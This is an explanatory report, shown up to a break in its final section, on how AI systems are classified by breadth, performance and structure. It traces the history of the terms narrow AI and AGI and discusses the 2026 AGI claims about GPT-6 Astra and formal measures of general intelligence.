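# Classifying AI systems by breadth, modularity and internal structure

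## What can be classified about an AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that people do by perceiving, reasoning or using language, such as reading an X-ray, choosing a chess move or drafting a contract. Writers usually sort these systems into two groups. Narrow AI is competent at one task or a small set of related tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be competent at most of the cognitive tasks people do, although definitions vary considerably. These labels don't describe how skilled a system is or how it is built, so two systems with the same label can have little else in common.

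An AI system can be classified separately by its breadth, its performance, its components and how much those components depend on one another. Breadth, or generality, is the range of different tasks the system can do to a stated standard. Performance, or depth, is how well it does each task, which researchers often express by comparison with skilled people. A component, or module, is a part with its own function and a boundary across which it exchanges information with the rest of the system. Dependence, or coupling, is the degree to which a change or failure in one component alters what the others do.

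Breadth has to be measured to a stated standard because the count depends on it. A program that writes passable verse in forty languages and good verse in two has a breadth of forty if the standard is passable verse, but two if the standard is good verse.

Breadth and performance can vary separately. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than any person but does almost nothing else. The first large language models, programs that produce text, would attempt nearly any subject but handled most of them poorly. Musser uses these examples in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* to argue that the level of intelligence is a second dimension, independent of generality. An excellent result on one task is therefore not evidence of breadth, and mistakes do not count against a system's breadth unless the chosen standard rules them out.

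The number of parts in a system and how much they depend on each other also vary separately. For example, two strings of lights can each have forty bulbs, but one dead bulb darkens the whole string if the bulbs are wired in series, while the other thirty-nine stay lit if they are wired in parallel.

### Networks, training and benchmarks

Most current AI systems contain at least one neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. The network takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or the positions of pieces on a board, multiplies and adds them through many successive layers, and outputs other numbers. The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time so that the outputs move closer to a target.

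AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, makes a convenient worked case because its network and training rule fit on two lines. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write the network as

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_{\theta}(s)$$

Here *s* is the position on the board and θ stands for all the parameters together. The output **p** is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and *v* is a single number that estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move the program searches ahead through continuations that the network rates as promising. The search produces a second list of move probabilities, **π**, from which the program picks its move. It plays both sides of the game this way, notes the final result *z*, and then adjusts θ to shrink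 a quantity called the loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The squared difference between *z* and *v* is large when the network's predicted outcome was far from the actual one. The logarithm term grows as the network's move probabilities diverge from the search's. The last term penalises large parameter values, and the constant *c* sets how heavily. Silver and colleagues repeated the adjustment 700,000 times, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and another 64 to train the network. They gave the program no knowledge of chess beyond the rules.

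A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word in a passage of text. That task is as specific as winning at chess, but a narrow training task does not determine how broad a system's competence will be. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued to Musser that predicting words well requires grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, and that a model that has acquired both can do things nobody directly trained it to do.

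Researchers mostly rely on benchmarks to find out what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different systems face the same test. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published results on about forty benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the operation of a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests professional work. These scores are not on a common scale. The 41.4% was the best result in OpenAI's comparison, ahead of 31.4% for the nearest rival, so it may reflect the difficulty of the test as much as a weakness in the model. Each benchmark measures performance on its own tasks, so measuring breadth requires combining many of them.

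### The model and the system around it

In this report, a model is a single trained network without the software around it. A language model on its own takes in text, and often images, and produces output, but it cannot open a file or send a message. A system is one or more models plus the tools, memory and controlling software that work with them to produce the behaviour. Engineers call the controlling software a harness. Fast Company Middle East describes it as the layer that lets a model work like an agent, which is a system that pursues a task through a series of actions. The model writes a request for an action, the harness carries it out and feeds back the result, and this repeats until the system finishes the task or stops without finishing it.

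OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives developers instructions that show which tasks the model performs and which their software must handle. A GPT-6 model can call for a tool and continue with other parts of the job while it waits, but the developer's application runs the tool, keeps track of unfinished work and returns the answer. OpenAI trained Astra to divide work among subagents, helper agents that run in parallel, but the developer has to build the system they run in. OpenAI also runs separate monitoring software that looks for misaligned behaviour and raises alerts. When a user watches an Astra agent fill in a form, they see the combined result of the model, the developer's software and OpenAI's monitoring.

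Reported results often describe the whole system, even when people attribute them to the model. One figure from Astra's launch was a 1.9-fold gain in speed on web tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Fast Company Middle East credited the gain to a new harness, while OpenAI attributed it to both the updated harness and the model's own efficiency. The comparison was with the previous model in the previous set-up, so the figure does not separate the two contributions. OpenAI also cautioned that its test results may differ slightly from what ChatGPT users get, because the background instructions and available tools are different.

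Tools can extend what a system can do without changing the model. A language model that makes mistakes in long multiplication will get the right answer if the harness gives it a calculator and it uses the calculator correctly. How broad or how good "Astra" is therefore depends on whether the name refers to the model or the whole system.

### Five example systems

Five systems, built over half a century, recur throughout.

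MYCIN was an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice using knowledge drawn from human experts. A Stanford University group developed it in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for patients with serious infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes two main parts: a knowledge base, made up mostly of if-then rules, and an inference engine that chained the rules together to reach a conclusion.

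IBM built Watson to play the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, in which contestants answer clues on almost any subject and lose money for wrong answers. Watson beat two human champions in January 2011 after almost four years of work, according to Ferrucci (2013), who led the project. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reports that the system combined more than 100 techniques for analysing language, finding possible answers and weighing evidence.

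AlphaZero plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by combining a neural network with a search procedure. It won 28 and drew 72 of 100 chess games against Stockfish, a champion program that relied on evaluation rules refined by human experts.

The software of a self-driving car converts readings from cameras and other sensors into steering, braking and acceleration. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis on such software and had opened them to the public in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo (2026) describes a design that combines fast processing for moment-to-moment control with a slower model for unusual situations.

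GPT-6 Astra is one of the most capable language models of its time. Franzen (2026) writes in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that, as an agent, it operates browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person would. It also writes software and carries out research tasks.

### Applying the questions

MYCIN shows that an AI system can perform well in a narrow field, since it had no competence outside infectious disease. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had actually received, and those of seven Stanford physicians and a medical student. Eight outside specialists judged the prescriptions without knowing that one set came from a computer. They rated 65% of MYCIN's as acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists among the physicians.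 The best of those five reached 62.5%, only two favourable ratings out of eighty fewer than MYCIN. Because that gap is small and there were only ten cases, it is safer to conclude that MYCIN was about as good as a specialist than that it was better.

Watson is harder to classify because its breadth depends on what counts as a different task. Ferrucci and colleagues examined 20,000 *Jeopardy!* clues and found 2,500 distinct words for the type of answer wanted, such as "maneuver" in a clue about chess. The 200 most common words accounted for less than half of the clues. Watson therefore covered a very broad range of subjects, but its activity was narrow, since it only answered short written clues. IBM and the show's producers agreed to leave out clues that depended on pictures or sound.

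Whether AlphaZero counts as general depends on whether the term is applied to the training method or the trained models. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm and nearly identical settings for chess, shogi and Go, but they trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. "General" is therefore a fair description of the method but not of any model it produced.

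Self-driving cars show why an AI system's breadth and its construction need to be classified separately. Tesla and Waymo both make software that drives, and people commonly describe their designs as opposites. Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end architecture, in which learned processing runs from sensor readings to driving decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on a single end-to-end system brings risks, a view that also suits Waymo commercially. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* disputes how different the designs are, citing a Waymo research model that maps raw camera data directly to driving outputs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) likewise puts one large model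 at the centre of the company's approach. The label "narrow AI" fits both products, so it can't be used to determine how much their designs differ.

### Why people classify AI systems

Classifying an AI system can help in deciding what to test. *The myth of the monolith* (Kerry and Mishra, 2025) argues that a system trained to predict how proteins fold has different risks from one that generates text, and needs different evaluation. MYCIN's examiners could draw up a sensible set of cases because they knew what the program was for. No comparable set exists for an agent that will attempt whatever a user types. Testing also depends on how the system's components are connected. When a developer replaces one component, earlier tests of the others remain informative if those components hardly depend on it, but the whole system has to be tested again if they depend on it heavily.

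Regulators need categories too, since a rule must specify what it covers. The European Union's AI Act, for example, has provisions aimed at large models. Kerry and Mishra worry that policy built around language models will neglect areas such as robotics and machine vision, and they favour sector-specific strategies. But they also report that general-purpose generative tools are taking over work that once needed specialised systems, which complicates that advice. A customer-service chatbot may now use one kind of model for conversation, classification and retrieval, tasks that previously required several. A category based on a product's purpose can therefore stay the same while the underlying technology becomes much broader. Similarly, a rule that covers only the model can miss abilities the system gains from its tools.

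Forecasters and investors also rely on these labels, especially AGI. OpenAI said that Astra probably marked the beginning of AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen). Musser observes that AGI arrived several years earlier by some older definitions, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties. A predicted date for AGI is therefore hard to check unless the forecaster also states which tasks count and how well a system must do them. For example, a forecast that a system will match experienced accountants on nine in ten of their tasks by 2028 could be proved wrong.

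## How AI came to be divided into narrow and general

The researchers who founded AI in the 1950s had little need for a separate term for general intelligence, since it was largely what they were trying to build. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) describes their aim as hardware or software with human-like general intelligence. The contrast between "narrow" and "general" AI became common only about half a century later, after researchers had found general methods weak and specialised programs more successful.

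### General methods and their limits

In 1956 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had a program that proved theorems in logic. They wanted to separate the parts of its problem-solving that were specific to logic from the rest. The result was the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they described in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1959).

A user gave GPS a starting situation, a goal, a set of operators (the allowed moves) and a table showing which operators reduce which kinds of difference. The program compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference and looked up an operator that would reduce it. If the operator could not be applied yet, GPS set a subgoal of reaching a situation where it could be, and applied the same procedure to that subgoal. Newell and Simon called this means-ends analysis. They illustrated it with a parent who has to get a child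 to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce. The car won't start without a new battery, so getting a battery becomes a subgoal, and phoning the repair shop becomes a subgoal of that.

Nothing in this procedure is specific to logic or to cars. The trouble is the number of possibilities. If *b* operators are available at each step and the solution takes *d* steps, there are

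$$b^{d}$$

sequences to consider. With ten operators and twelve steps, that is a trillion. A good table of differences that leaves only two sensible operators at each step cuts the number to 4,096. But a person had to work out that table for each new kind of problem, so much of the program's power came from knowledge that its users had supplied.

George Ernst and Newell tested how widely the method applied in *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving* (1969). The program handled eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi, symbolic integration and the parsing of sentences. This was broad for its time, but most of the problems were small. Newell drew the general lesson in *Heuristic Programming: Ill-Structured Problems*, also from 1969. He used the term "weak" for methods that assume little about a problem, and therefore apply to many problems but have little to exploit in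 any of them.

### MYCIN and the turn to expert systems

Edward Feigenbaum, Bruce Buchanan and Joshua Lederberg took the opposite approach at Stanford. Their program DENDRAL used a large amount of chemists' knowledge to work out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometer readings. In *On Generality and Problem Solving* (1971), the three argued that general problem-solvers were too weak a basis for high-performance systems, which depended on specific knowledge.

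Edward Shortliffe's program MYCIN applied this idea to blood infections and later to meningitis. By the end of the 1970s it had about 500 rules. One was that if the infection is a primary bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood with no other known source), the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (strength 0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

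MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it gathered every rule with a conclusion about the organism's identity and treated each rule's conditions as new questions. It used further rules to answer those questions where it had them, and otherwise prompted the doctor for the answers. Once it had a list of likely organisms, a separate procedure chose a small set of drugs that would cover them and checked the choice against the patient's allergies and other risks. The doctor could also ask why the program needed certain information, and it displayed the rule it was working on.

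Medical evidence is rarely certain, so MYCIN attached a number between −1 and 1, called a certainty factor, to each conclusion. It took the least certain of a rule's conditions and multiplied that by the strength of the rule. If the three conditions above had certainties of 1, 0.8 and 1, the rule would support *Bacteroides* to degree 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. When two rules supported the same conclusion to degrees *x* and *y*, MYCIN combined them as

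$$CF = x + y(1 - x)$$

A second rule with a support of 0.4 would raise 0.56 to about 0.74. Each new piece of evidence closes part of the remaining gap to certainty, and the order of the evidence doesn't affect the result.

MYCIN was narrow because of its medical rules, but its inference engine, like GPS, was fairly general. William van Melle showed this by removing the medical rules to leave a shell called EMYCIN, which other developers filled with rules about lung function or structural engineering.

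John McCarthy, who coined the name "artificial intelligence", gave an example of what those rules left out in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of the disease long before then. MYCIN's rules included nothing about what happens to a patient over time, or even that patients can die.

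In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), McCarthy wrote that AI programs had obviously lacked generality in 1958 and still did. One symptom was that a small addition to what a program was meant to do often required a complete rewrite. Another was that nobody knew how to build a database of common-sense facts, such as what happens when objects are moved or how buying and selling work, that any program could use. He credited the General Problem Solver (GPS) as the first system to separate goals and subgoals from the subject matter. But he thought it had failed as a general problem-solver, because most problems don't consist of transforming one expression into another by fixed rules.

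McCarthy wanted to write common-sense knowledge in formal logic, but common-sense rules have too many exceptions to list in advance. An axiom that birds can fly, for example, needs exceptions for penguins and dead birds. He therefore worked on forms of logic in which a default conclusion can be withdrawn when new facts arrive. By his own account, the general database still did not exist in 1987. Researchers had a clear complaint about specialised programs, but no working alternative and no agreed name for one.

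### Strong and weak AI

The philosopher John Searle introduced a different division in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He used "weak AI" for the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and understands things.

Searle argued against strong AI with a thought experiment, the Chinese room. He imagined himself locked in a room, receiving Chinese writing and following English instructions for which symbols to send back. The instructions were so good that people outside couldn't tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he understood no Chinese. Since a computer also manipulates symbols by rule, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Critics replied that the understanding might belong to the whole arrangement of man, rules and paper. Searle answered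 that he could memorise the rules, do everything in his head and still not understand Chinese.

This dispute was about whether a program could have a mind, not how many tasks it could do. Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories, such as one about a man who orders a hamburger in a restaurant. The program was extremely narrow, but the claim that it understood the stories was still a strong AI claim. Searle could also deny that a program had a mind even if it could do every job a person can.

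The two distinctions are easy to confuse, because "strong" also means powerful and because the only minds people know well are broad ones. IBM's guide to types of AI treats the two pairs of terms as synonyms, with narrow AI "also known as Weak AI" and AGI "also known as Strong AI". Searle's Chinese room argument takes for granted that a machine's answers could be as good as a person's, but on IBM's usage he would seem to have argued that AGI is impossible.

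### The origins of "AGI" and "narrow AI"

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He worried that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would set off an unstable arms race, since a country could double its forces in hours and would gain by striking first. He used the term for AI that could replace people throughout a war economy. His definition required systems to rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, to "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and to be usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. His examples included running a mine or a factory, piloting an aircraft and planning a battle. Gubrud added that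 such systems need not be conscious, so his definition did not depend on Searle's question.

The phrase didn't catch on from Gubrud's paper. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gives the better-known history in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011). In about 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but found nothing better. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

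Another participant, Peter Voss, remembers the choice as more collective. In *Origin of the Term AGI* (2019), he recalled that he, Goertzel and Legg selected the term together. Both accounts trace the term to the same small group, but Goertzel dates the book to 2005 and Voss to 2007.

Goertzel avoided the term "strong AI" because Searle had already given it another meaning, and because its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insult to programs such as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten the world chess champion. He also liked that "general" recalled the "g factor", or general intelligence, that psychologists infer from IQ tests. But he considered the word problematic, since every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than others.

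"Narrow AI" has a less certain origin. Goertzel credits the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil with pairing the term with "strong AI". Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) uses it for AI that performs a specific useful function that once required human intelligence. Someone may well have used the term earlier, since both words are so ordinary. Kurzweil's pairing also helped to blur Searle's distinction, because it contrasted "narrow", a word about breadth, with "strong", which Searle had used for a claim about minds.

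Goertzel and his colleagues kept "narrow" and replaced "strong" with "general". In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel describes a narrow system as unable to apply what it has learned to very different contexts or to interpret a task flexibly in light of the wider world. If its task changes even slightly, a person typically has to reprogram or reconfigure it. McCarthy had made a similar complaint about rewrites, and Goertzel made the problem part of his definition of narrow AI.

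The new term also reflected an assumption about research. In 2014 Goertzel proposed what he called the core AGI hypothesis, that building systems with broad scope and strong generalisation is qualitatively different from building narrower ones. If he was right, improving a narrow system such as MYCIN would not bring general intelligence closer, and research on general intelligence needed its own conferences and methods. Researchers continued to disagree about whether this difference exists, but for a long time the dispute had little practical effect because every AI system in use was plainly narrow.

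### Language models and the claim that AGI had arrived

Large language models made the classification much harder. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that the leading chatbots of the day had achieved the most important parts of AGI. The models could discuss a wide range of topics, perform many kinds of task and work in many languages, and some could handle images or sound as well as text. They could also learn a new task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt, whereas a narrow system needs explicit training for each task.

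The two authors accepted that the models had many flaws and compared them with ENIAC, the American computer of 1945. People now regard ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though later machines far surpassed it, because its operators could program it for new kinds of calculation.

Agüera y Arcas has since put more weight on language itself, telling Musser that it is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Evidence from people complicates this claim, since some patients who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language and reasoning so cleanly.

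Other writers class the same kind of system as narrow. IBM does so with ChatGPT because it is limited to the single task of text-based chat, although users can ask for many different things in a chat. Goertzel had a stronger reason for calling the models of 2023 narrow. He accepted that they could do a wider range of tasks than any individual person, but argued that this range was limited to some subset of the tasks that already appeared on the internet. People had invented many of those tasks within the past century, and he saw no sign that a model trained on them could invent new ones.

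Later models have weakened that argument, at least in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, obtained with GPT-6 Astra's help, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. No one could have copied that result from the internet. A defender of Goertzel's view could still say that improving a known bound is an existing type of task, so the proof doesn't settle whether a model can open up a new field. But "closed" can no longer mean limited to reproducing what people already know how to do.

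The other main objection is that a system that attempts everything may still be too unreliable to depend on, especially over long tasks. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, and errors are independent and go uncorrected, it will complete a twenty-step task without a mistake only about 36% of the time. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (September 2026) made a related point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. Judging by the reports so far, he called the model impressive and a genuine advance, but said the key question was how robust its abilities were. He expected it to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended work in the real world.

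The ENIAC comparison is a fair answer to the claim that errors make a system narrow, because ENIAC was a general-purpose machine even though its valves failed every few days. The comparison doesn't help someone deciding whether to hand a job to an AI system, who needs more reliability than Agüera y Arcas and Norvig required when they judged some AI systems to be general in 2023.

### The announcements of September 2026

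OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra, that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report quoted by the technology writer Siegler. Asked whether he was making a formal declaration, Brockman said that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

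Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was less guarded. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he announced on X that weekend that Astra, trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, had achieved AGI. Huang had already declared AGI achieved in March. Fortune (2026) reported that the podcaster Lex Fridman had then offered him an unusual test, which was whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. If AGI had arrived by March, Astra couldn't have brought it about, unless Huang was using a different test in September.

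*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published by the AGI Society, which grew out of Goertzel's research community, points out that neither man's statement specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. It then compares Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but Brockman did not show that Astra met that definition. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that even this definition rests on a value judgement, since what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward.

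Both companies also stood to gain from the claim, because Nvidia sells the chips and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales suggested that OpenAI needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also thought it was close or "sort of" here.

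Gubrud's 1997 definition, the oldest known for the term, would have given a clearer answer than either announcement. It requires AI that can do the thinking in essentially any industrial or military operation, including running a factory and flying an aircraft. OpenAI's launch results covered computer use, coding, science, cybersecurity and office work, but did not include tests of running a factory or flying an aircraft. The results were good evidence that Astra was broad, but they did not show that it met Gubrud's definition.

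### Replies from the term's early users

Legg, by then Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that it was too early to say AGI had been achieved. He and his co-directors were using "AGI" to mean a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Legg also doubted that Astra met OpenAI's own, economic definition. TVBS's *DeepMind共同創辦人警告AI發展不能超越安全 籲審慎看待AGI* reports that he stood by his long-standing forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. Like Brockman, Legg had a stake in the question, because he works for one of OpenAI's main competitors, but he did state which definition he was applying.

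Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it did nothing he couldn't do on his own, though it was faster, and that it still lacked a creative spark. The first point is a weak objection to calling a system general, since a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would be very broad. The second fits his older view that a general system should be able to go beyond the tasks people have already shown it.

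Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected to how the models learn. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet or use so much computing power on simple queries. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less and would still reason better. By that standard, a model could do every task people do and still fall short, because Bach judged a system by how efficiently it acquires its abilities as well as by how many it has.

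## Defining breadth mathematically

Any measure of breadth needs a set of tasks and a weight for each one. If $p_t$ is a system's score on task *t*, and $w_t$ is the weight of that task, with all the weights adding up to 1, the simplest measure is a weighted average:

$$B = \sum_{t} w_t \, p_t$$

Researchers who try to define breadth, or general intelligence, mostly disagree about which tasks to include, how to weight them, and whether to score what a system can already do or how efficiently it learns. For example, a pocket calculator that gets full marks in arithmetic and zero on everything else scores 0.9 overall if arithmetic carries 90% of the weight, but 0.01 if it carries 1%.

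### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter condensed many earlier definitions of intelligence into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part of that phrase mathematically, producing a measure that covers almost every conceivable task.

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is whatever responds to those actions with new observations and a number called a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. Always guessing one head is the best policy with fair coins, but another guess may be better if the coins are biased, and a good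 agent would eventually notice this and switch. Almost any game, test or problem can be described this way.

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

*E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in one of these environments, μ. *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. μ's weight is 2 to the power of minus *K*(μ), so it halves with each extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

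Legg and Hutter couldn't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They gave simpler ones more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits these numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be the wrong answer on an intelligence test.

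The chess computer Deep Blue scores poorly on this measure because chess is a single environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns in any other. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very crude learner, which keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action and usually repeats whichever has been most rewarding. The crude learner scores higher because it gains a little reward in a vast number of environments.

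The emphasis on simplicity also has a drawback. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, which is about a dozen characters of ordinary text, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the environments at or below that level. An agent could therefore do badly in nearly all complex environments with little effect on its score.

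### The problem of the reference machine

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because finding *K* for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever, and there is no general way to tell which ones will stop. Legg and Hutter therefore presented their formula as a definition, not a test. They suggested approximating it by running an agent in a large sample of simulated environments and replacing *K* with a measure that includes a program's running time as well as its length. José Hernández-Orallo had already used such a measure to build a test of letter sequences. The sequence a, d, g, j (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, and harder sequences have higher values.

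A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter's formula assumes a particular idealised computer, called the reference machine. Changing the reference machine changes *K* by no more than a constant, because a program for one machine will run on another with a translator of fixed length. But *K* is an exponent in the formula, so a 20-bit translator can change the weight of an environment by a factor of about a million.

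*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how heavily an agent's score can depend on the weights given to environments. It describes an environment where one first action brings the maximum reward forever and the other brings none. A legitimate, if perverse, choice assigns 99.9% of the total weight to this environment. Any agent that happens to start with the rewarded action then scores above 0.999, however stupidly it behaves afterwards, and any agent that starts with the other action scores below 0.001.

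They then proved that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of weights. AIXI, the theoretical agent that Legg and Hutter used to define the maximum of their scale, can score near the minimum if its reference machine differs from the one used to score it.

Legg and Hutter's definition needs someone to choose the weights, by choosing a programming language. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple reference machines to matter little for highly capable agents. Leike and Hutter accept that the machines in their proofs ought to count as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. An examiner could require a machine with a short translator to some standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard.

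### Efficiency at learning new skills

Legg and Hutter did not care how an agent acquired its abilities. They said that a gigantic table of precomputed answers would count as intelligent if it performed well across enough environments. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, took nearly the opposite view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a known task by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. When a person plays chess well, we can infer a general ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer the same of a chess program, because the intelligence may have belonged to its programmers.

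Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out several details, his measure has this form:

$$\text{intelligence} \;\propto\; \underset{\text{tasks in scope}}{\text{average}} \left[ \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}} \right]$$

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system's experience has prepared it for. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after ten hands and the other after ten million. Chollet would call the first far more intelligent, even though both would get the same score on an ordinary benchmark. Joscha Bach relies on a similar idea when he complains that models have to read the whole internet.

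The examiner still has to choose which tasks are in scope, and the full formula also weights each task by its value. Chollet chose the tasks that fit within human experience, and accepted that this makes human intelligence general only "in a limited sense".

He also set out a scale of how far a system can generalise:

| Degree | What the system can handle | Chollet's example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases with no uncertainty | A noughts-and-crosses program that checks every possible game |
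| Local | New cases of a known task | A program that tells cats from dogs in photographs it hasn't seen |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a category of related tasks | A robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks across a wide range of subjects | People |

AlphaZero fits best at the local level, because each of its networks handles new positions in a game with fixed rules. Waymo's taxis are harder to place. They handle situations on the road that no engineer foresaw, but they operate only in particular cities. Chollet's driving example of the broad level was a car with "level 5" autonomy, which could drive anywhere a person can. In 2019 he thought that arguably no AI system had reached the broad level. GPT-6 Astra's part in the new result on prime numbers is evidence that this judgement does not hold in 2026, at least in mathematics.

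Chollet's distinction between known and unknown tasks implies that adding more tasks to a benchmark doesn't by itself make it a test of generality, because developers can prepare for every task on the list. The tasks need to be new to the developers as well as to the system. An examiner also has to estimate the system's prior knowledge, which is manageable for a small program but very difficult for a language model trained on much of the internet.

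### Separating capability from generality

A system can get a high average score by doing moderately well on every task or by doing very well on some and badly on others. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these cases by sorting tasks by difficulty instead of by subject. It defines an agent as fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, whether that level is high or low.

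They plot the agent's success rate ψ (the share of tasks it gets right) against difficulty *h*. Capability is the area under this curve:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h) \, dh$$

To see how the successes are distributed, they calculate a second integral, *M*, which gives more weight to success on harder tasks. From this they obtain the spread *S*, and generality Γ is its reciprocal:

$$M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh, \qquad S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

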